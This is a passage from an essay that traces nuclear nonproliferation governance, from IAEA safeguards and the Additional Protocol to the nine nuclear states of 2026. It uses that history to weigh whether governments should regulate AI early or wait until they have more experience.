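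According to the IAEA, its Board called in April 1970 for a committee to work out what the new inspections would involve, and the committee took 82 sessions to agree. One compromise held down what developing countries would pay towards inspections. Under the resulting "comprehensive" agreements, a country declares all its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration.

The treaty was still weak. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992, and several countries with active weapons programmes also stayed out at first. India's nuclear test in 1974 led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The same year, exporting countries published a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. Some of them had been drafting the list since 1971.

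The next shock came from Iraq. Its hidden enrichment programme showed that comprehensive safeguards had a serious flaw, because inspectors focused mainly on what a country had declared. Mayhew (2023), in *Proactive or Reactive*, traces how the agency responded:

1. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to make special inspections, and agreed that countries should hand over the designs of new plants earlier.
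2. In 1993 an advisory group suggested routine environmental sampling, and the agency began a two-year programme to develop and test this and other ideas.
3. In 1995 the staff sorted the measures into those the agency could already take and those that needed new legal authority.
4. A special committee negotiated the second group, and on 15 May 1997 the Board approved them as the Model Additional Protocol.

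A country that accepts the Additional Protocol must give the IAEA more information and let inspectors into more places to look for undeclared activities. Mayhew concludes that the reform was a reaction to Iraq, reinforced by the case of North Korea. But delegates to an NPT conference had already drafted recommendations for stronger safeguards in 1990, and Mayhew thinks some of them might have gone ahead without a shock. The crisis mostly supplied the political will. The agency, its inspectors and the right to make special inspections already existed.

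Governments made the 1997 Additional Protocol voluntary to get it approved. In June 2025, it was in force in 144 states but not in 47 others that had safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it.

The same report describes a rule that outlived its usefulness. In the early 1970s the IAEA excused countries with very little nuclear material from most inspections, and even from giving an initial account of what they had. Its Board decided to tighten this exemption in 2005, but each country has to agree to the change, and twenty years later 13 still had the old version. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about those countries' nuclear material. Correcting even an obscure rule can take decades when every country concerned has to consent.

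### Kennedy's warning and the nine nuclear states

On 21 March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 "unless we are successful", and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing 15, 20 or 25 of them.

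Nine states had nuclear weapons in June 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons that remained on their territory after the Soviet Union broke up.

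Kennedy's numbers came from a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who expected eight more countries to be able to get the bomb by 1973. Robichaud lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara judged reasonably well which countries could build a bomb, but he was poor at predicting which ones would. Only four of the eight ever built one, and only China and Israel had done so by 1973. The list also left out Pakistan and North Korea, which later built bombs.

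Other forecasters made the same mistake. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, was generalising from three countries when he wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. After India's test, the CIA named ten more countries that might follow. Forecasts could also underestimate how soon a country would get the bomb. Months before the Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949, an American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

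Kennedy's remark was a conditional warning, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban less than five months later, and fear of the future he described helped produce the NPT.

Robichaud gives four reasons why so few countries built the bomb:

- **Alliances.** The superpowers protected their allies, and expected them to do without bombs of their own.
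- **Controls.** Safeguards and export rules made a bomb slower, costlier and riskier to build.
- **Pressure.** A country caught trying could face sanctions or an air strike.
- **Norms.** Most governments came to see nuclear weapons as useless to them or shameful to acquire.

He thinks norms may have mattered most. That is hard to establish, because a country that never wanted the bomb looks like one that a norm held back. Individual cases help a little. American pressure in the 1970s on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, is good evidence that alliances and pressure worked together. Sweden had no formal ally and gave up its programme in the 1960s, before the NPT was in force, so cost and domestic opinion probably counted for more there. No single cause fits every country, and early governance explains only part of the result. Vermeer says Atoms for Peace probably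 sped up the spread of weapons, but also quotes the view that it produced many of the most important parts of today's system.

The same system did much less to restrain countries that already had the bomb. Robichaud writes that the superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. There were about 12,200 in the world in January 2026, but SIPRI expects the total to start rising again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February. In May the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. By October Iran, still at war with the United States, was deciding whether to stay in the treaty, according to Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). A member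 can leave on three months' notice. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and that number could still rise.

### The case for using a brief opening

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" in 1984 for a short period when a major change becomes possible. A window opens when people are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the politics favour action, all at the same time. In 1946 there was attention and a workable proposal, but the politics soon stopped favouring action. All three conditions held for the Additional Protocol after 1991.

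One view is that governments can still regulate AI companies and should do so before the companies become too powerful. As an industry grows, it gains money, employees and voters who depend on it, and it can use them to resist new rules. The companies that enter first also get to lobby first, so they may win rules that favour their own way of building AI.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is probably the most careful statement of this position. It argues from the history of the internet that early design choices and security protocols shape the problems governments face later, so developers should build in safety from the start. It warns that the opportunity to set effective rules may not last. It also points out that if policymakers do not act, others will still make the decisions. When Robert Morris, a student, released a program that disabled much of the early internet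 in 1988, few rules covered such a case, so the courts had to apply existing laws.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that if a very capable system could cause irreversible harm, rules that arrive after its release are too late. It also argues that early rules have network effects, because each country that adopts them gives others more reason to do the same. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that regulators' work takes years and AI developers can overtake it in months.

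Early choices may also become part of the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* suggests that how companies now train models to behave, and to rank instructions from different people, could leave "foundational imprints" on later models. This is plausible, but developers retrain models often, so these choices may be much easier to change than a reactor design.

### The case for waiting

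The opposing view is that early rules are mostly guesses, and that a bad guess can last. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the fullest recent version. It argues that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experimentation, and that rules tailored to one technology make the law less coherent and less adaptable. On this view, what the California report treats as a gap is the system working, because a well-tested legal system rarely needs special rules when courts can apply its general ones, on matters such as negligence and fraud, to new cases.

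Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* describes how the window for AI policy opened in 2022, before most of the truly dangerous abilities existed, so campaigners had to ask for laws against dangers nobody could yet point to. This has been less of an obstacle since the incidents of 2026, which tends to support the view that experience makes rules easier to pass.

The nuclear treaties followed a similar pattern. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the superpowers turned to test bans, non-proliferation and arms limits after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought them close to war. He calls for the United States and China to move rapidly to arms control rather than wait for an AI equivalent of that crisis.

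Some writers take a middle position. *Radical Optionality* accepts that early rules can lock in mistakes and that late ones can come after the chance to act has passed. It recommends that governments build their ability to regulate now, because hiring and training experts takes years whatever rules they later choose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects an AI agency to gain powers step by step, as the IAEA did. Robichaud likewise tells people worried about AI not to despair if the first rules look weak.

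### How far the nuclear record settles the dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how easily governments can repair a bad rule and how likely they are to get a second chance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a good rule is worth 10 points if adopted now and 6 if adopted later, and no rule is worth nothing. Suppose also that a rule written now has a 40 percent chance of being good, while one written later, after more experience, is certain to be good.

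If a bad rule is permanent and worth −4 points, acting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6 points on average. Waiting is worth 6 points multiplied by the chance of a second opening, so it is better if that chance is above 27 percent. But if governments can repair a bad rule and make it worth 3 points, acting now is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 points on average. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a second opening is at least 97 percent.

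Early nuclear decisions were easier to correct at home than abroad, which favours acting early on domestic rules and taking more care with international ones. Congress undid state ownership in eight years and split the AEC after twenty, while the IAEA is still trying to correct an exemption from the 1970s. An expiry date can prompt a review but does not guarantee one. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and its members seriously debated its future in 1995 before making it permanent, but Congress has simply kept renewing the cap on nuclear liability.

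The history after 1946 gives more support to waiting, because new opportunities for nuclear governance followed that year's failure in 1953, the mid-1960s, 1974 and 1991. None led to international ownership, so a government that wants something as radical as the ADA has more reason to hurry than one that wants inspections.

The later openings were also useful because an institution already existed. The NPT's negotiators could assign inspections to an agency with a decade of experience, and the response to Iraq took six years even with trained inspectors and a legal basis already in place. This is good support for the advice in *Radical Optionality*, but weaker support for writing detailed technical rules now. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's technical assumptions, that plutonium could be denatured and that uranium was scarce, both turned out to be wrong, and a treaty based on them would have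 needed major revisions within a few years.

Atoms for Peace suggests that delaying rules is most dangerous when governments or companies are handing over things they cannot take back. Suppliers exported reactors and published the chemistry of plutonium extraction before the IAEA had any general safeguards, and no later rule could undo either. Publishing the weights of a powerful AI model is similar, so a government could reasonably restrict it early and leave rules on ordinary uses of AI until it knows more.

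The nuclear record doesn't show whether there will be enough time to learn how to govern AI. Forty years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the Additional Protocol, and AI developers may reach the most dangerous systems in a small fraction of that time. People can learn from a crisis only if the first serious one leaves them able to respond, as the shocks that improved the nuclear rules did. India's test killed nobody, inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis ended without a war, partly through luck.
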